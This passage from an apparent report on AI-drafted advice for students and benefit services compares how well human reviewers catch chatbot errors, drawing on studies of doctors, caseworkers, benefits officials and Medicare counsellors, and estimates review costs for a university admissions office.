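The doctors in the medical experiment each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four, and at least 13 missed the error in each faulty draft. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the errors included potentially harmful omissions as well as false statements, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since doctors missed the errors in about 67% of the faulty drafts, they must have edited roughly a quarter of them and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that somebody checked the draft properly.

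The experiment closest to student advice involved caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each. Two experts had confirmed the correct answers. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

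Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% correct) got 57% right, and those with suggestions from the most accurate (96% to 100% correct) got 76% right. The suggestions helped, but caseworkers, who chose the final answer, still got about a quarter of the questions wrong when the chatbot was almost always right.

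To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that had appeared with one.

| Suggestion shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Wrong | 19% |

A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy. It cut accuracy by about two-thirds on easy questions, which 75% of the control group answered correctly, though only four of the 35 questions were easy.

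These figures can be used to estimate roughly how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If it is right with probability p, caseworkers using it will be right 0.73p + 0.19(1 − p) of the time. That exceeds 0.38 once p is above about 0.36, so even a poor chatbot helps on hard questions. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy only from 75% to 85%, so the chatbot would have to be right more than 80% of the time to help. The calculation assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally often, as Gosciak and colleagues observed. The correlation between caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero.

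The experiment probably makes reviewers look worse than they would be at work. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and the stakes were low. About 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, although their accuracy wasn't significantly different from the others'. On the other hand, the caseworkers didn't have to write a good prompt themselves. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76% of a sample that it had to answer in its own words.

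*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the company's own summary by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports an estimated 40% gain in accuracy. This seems to be a relative figure, equal to about 20 percentage points on a base of 49%. In a separate 14-week pilot, about 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, averaging 14 prompts each, and use declined over time.

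### When review works better

Reviewers did better in a Colorado study of officials' decisions on unemployment benefits. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model draft the follow-up questions that officials send to workers and employers. Eight officials produced 788 sets of questions, with and without the model, and quality reviewers compared them without knowing which sets had been written with the model.

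The officials used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. But using the tool brought no measurable gain over working alone. Average drafting time fell by four seconds and quality was about the same, though all eight officials called the tool useful. The two who said it often suggested topics they might have missed did improve.

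The result for clinical notes is even better. The review *For the record* cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

The difference probably comes from what reviewers could compare the draft with. The Colorado officials had the claim in front of them, and they were drafting questions, which can't be false in the way an answer can. A clinician usually remembers the conversation that a note describes. Like the caseworkers, an adviser reading a plausible draft about a scholarship may have neither the source page nor a clear memory of the rule. A checklist of the conditions that decide the answer to each common question would give the adviser something to compare the draft with, and would help most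 with omissions.

### Reviewing 2,000 drafts a day

Suppose an admissions office handles 2,000 questions a day, roughly the load at the Higher School of Economics during the application season. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each draft answer, checking one day's answers would take about 67 hours, or a full working day for nine people.

Two minutes per draft may be optimistic. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt-advice charity Money Advice Trust, reports that over 45% of some 500 AI-drafted letters were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. But each letter summarised a past conversation, so there was less to look up. Clinicians in one simulation took 4.5 minutes per note. At that speed, 2,000 drafts would take 150 hours.

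If 10% of the drafts are wrong, about the rate for GOV.UK Chat, 200 need correcting. The number that still go out is:

wrong answers sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)

| Share of errors caught | Wrong answers sent per day |
|---|---|
| 88% (as with the clinical notes) | about 25 |
| 70% (assumed) | 60 |
| 33% (as with the doctors) | about 133 |

Under the middle assumption, the office pays for 67 hours of work a day and still sends 60 wrong answers. If reviewers also introduce errors into 2% of the 1,800 correct drafts, the office sends 36 more wrong answers a day.

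The office could instead spend the same hours on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 drafts concern legal status, large sums or final deadlines, and these harder questions account for 80 of the 200 errors. Reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each of the 400, enough to open the official page and check its conditions. The table is based on the assumption that they catch 90% of the errors in these drafts and that nobody reviews the other 1,600.

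| | High-risk errors sent | Other errors sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for every draft | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Ten minutes for high-risk drafts only | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Reviewing by risk more than doubles the number of wrong answers but cuts the serious ones by two-thirds. It does less harm overall if a high-risk error is more than about five times as harmful as an ordinary one (24h + 36 equals 8h + 120 when h, the ratio of the two harms, is 5.25), which seems likely for questions about legal status. An office that gave each high-risk draft five minutes would need 33 hours, and could use some of the time saved to check a sample of the other drafts.

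Sorting is the weak point. If the program mistakes 10% of the high-risk questions for routine ones, eight errors in the answers to those questions go out unreviewed, and the daily total of serious errors rises from 8 to about 15. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the system answer routine informational questions without review when a source answers them directly. That is reasonable for a library's opening hours, but a scholarship deadline also has a direct source, and a student who gets the wrong date may lose the award. The question about Puerto Rico also looked routine. Sorting questions by the harm a wrong answer could do is therefore safer than sorting them by how easy they look.

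### Approving answers in advance

At California State University, Northridge, staff approve the chatbot's answers in advance instead of reviewing each reply. The text-message chatbot, CSUNny, matches a student's question to a stored answer and doesn't generate new text. If no match is likely enough, it passes the question to a staff member, whose reply is then added to the stored answers. Using stored answers prevents the chatbot from inventing scholarships, but it can still pick the wrong answer or give an outdated one, as happened at the Los Angeles colleges. A mistake in a stored answer will also reach everyone who asks that question until somebody corrects it.

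CSUNny mainly sends reminders. Mata, Russell and Page (*Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2026) followed about 8,700 students for four years, half of them chosen at random to receive its messages. Among students who had not yet registered for classes, a reminder raised the share who did so by 16 August by 34 percentage points. After a second reminder, the difference was only two points, because most students had registered by then anyway. Two reminders about a required summer course raised enrolment by 11 and 20 points.

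The messages got students to complete an administrative step on time, which is valuable when being late means losing a place or a grant. They had no detectable effect on grades, credits, persistence or graduation. The trial did not measure how often CSUNny's answers were wrong.

It needed ongoing work from staff. A communications specialist in the registrar's office wrote all the messages, an average of 78 campaigns a year, while colleagues read the replies and added to the stored answers. To send reminders to particular students, staff needed lists from other offices, such as the financial aid office's record of who had not applied. These targeted campaigns fell from 30 in the first year to fewer than five in the last. Mata and colleagues suggest that sharing the data may have been too much work to sustain.

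### Admissions with "no humans, no hassle"

Some companies advertise the absence of staff as an advantage. Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas admissions work?* (2025) quotes the slogan of INSELECT, a fully automated platform for selecting students, in its title. Edysor, an Indian consultancy, offers artificial voices that it says can handle thousands of calls at once. These services could reach students when no adviser is available, but the article gives no error rates for them.

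Thomas Lancaster, a computing specialist at Imperial College London, told the magazine that the biggest problem is wrong information. He said that if every student gets a different answer, a university can't easily keep track of what they were told and may recruit some of them under false pretences. Saving the conversations and reviewing a sample would address part of this, but only after students had received the answers.

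Removing people from the advice can also shift the checking to universities. Another Indian firm, iSchoolConnect, recommends courses from a list of more than 300,000 and lets students apply to several universities at once. Cato Rolea of Ecctis, a British company that evaluates foreign qualifications, said such practices can leave university staff with "massive bottlenecks" of applications, many of them nonsensical.

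Some of the companies in the article still use staff. ApplyBoard says people remain involved in its AI systems, and INTO University Partnerships said it did not yet use generative AI because students' futures are at stake. Some of the critics' other objections are about privacy and bias in choosing students rather than the accuracy of the advice.

### The student as the last reviewer

When nobody else reviews an answer, the operator usually relies on the student to check it, and provides a warning that AI can make mistakes and a link to the official page. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can make people distrust correct answers. A general warning appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help students tell correct answers from wrong ones.

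Links are more promising because they lead to the rule itself. But Moffatt relied on the Air Canada chatbot's answer even though it linked to a page stating the opposite rule. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found citations increase people's stated trust in an answer, but they were still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. In the AdvisorX trial, clear citations helped ease advisers' concerns. If people trust an answer more because it has a link but don't open the link, a wrong answer becomes more persuasive.

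Students also have less reason than staff to check an answer. They came to the chatbot to avoid reading a long page, and may not know which sentence on it matters. An answer that states the conditions that decide the outcome would at least tell them what to check, though its effect would need testing.

### How often are human advisers wrong?

The fair comparison for a chatbot is the adviser the student would otherwise ask. Researchers seldom measure advisers' errors, but Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*. They sent mystery shoppers to counsellors who give free advice on Medicare, the U.S. health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. These counsellors are trained and certified, and the shoppers asked about eligibility, costs and deadlines. The table gives the average across questions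 in 184 completed sessions.

| Counsellor's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 40.0% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 34.3% |
| No substantive answer | 18.1% |
| Incorrect | 6.7% |

Outright errors were fairly rare, but the counsellors often left out something important. They did much worse than average on some subjects. For example, 21% gave incorrect information when asked about long-term care by shoppers who expected to qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

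In the June 2026 voting test, six AI models gave inaccurate answers to 6% of English questions, close to the counsellors' 6.7%. This shows that people can make errors at a similar rate, but the subjects and marking rules differ too much to conclude that counsellors and models are equally reliable. The counsellors also declined or deflected questions far more often than models usually do, which may have kept their errors down.

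Face to face, 52% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 36% by phone. Of 261 attempted phone consultations, 122 failed, most often because nobody called back within two working days. A university that plans to refer doubtful questions to its advisers should measure both their accuracy and their response times.
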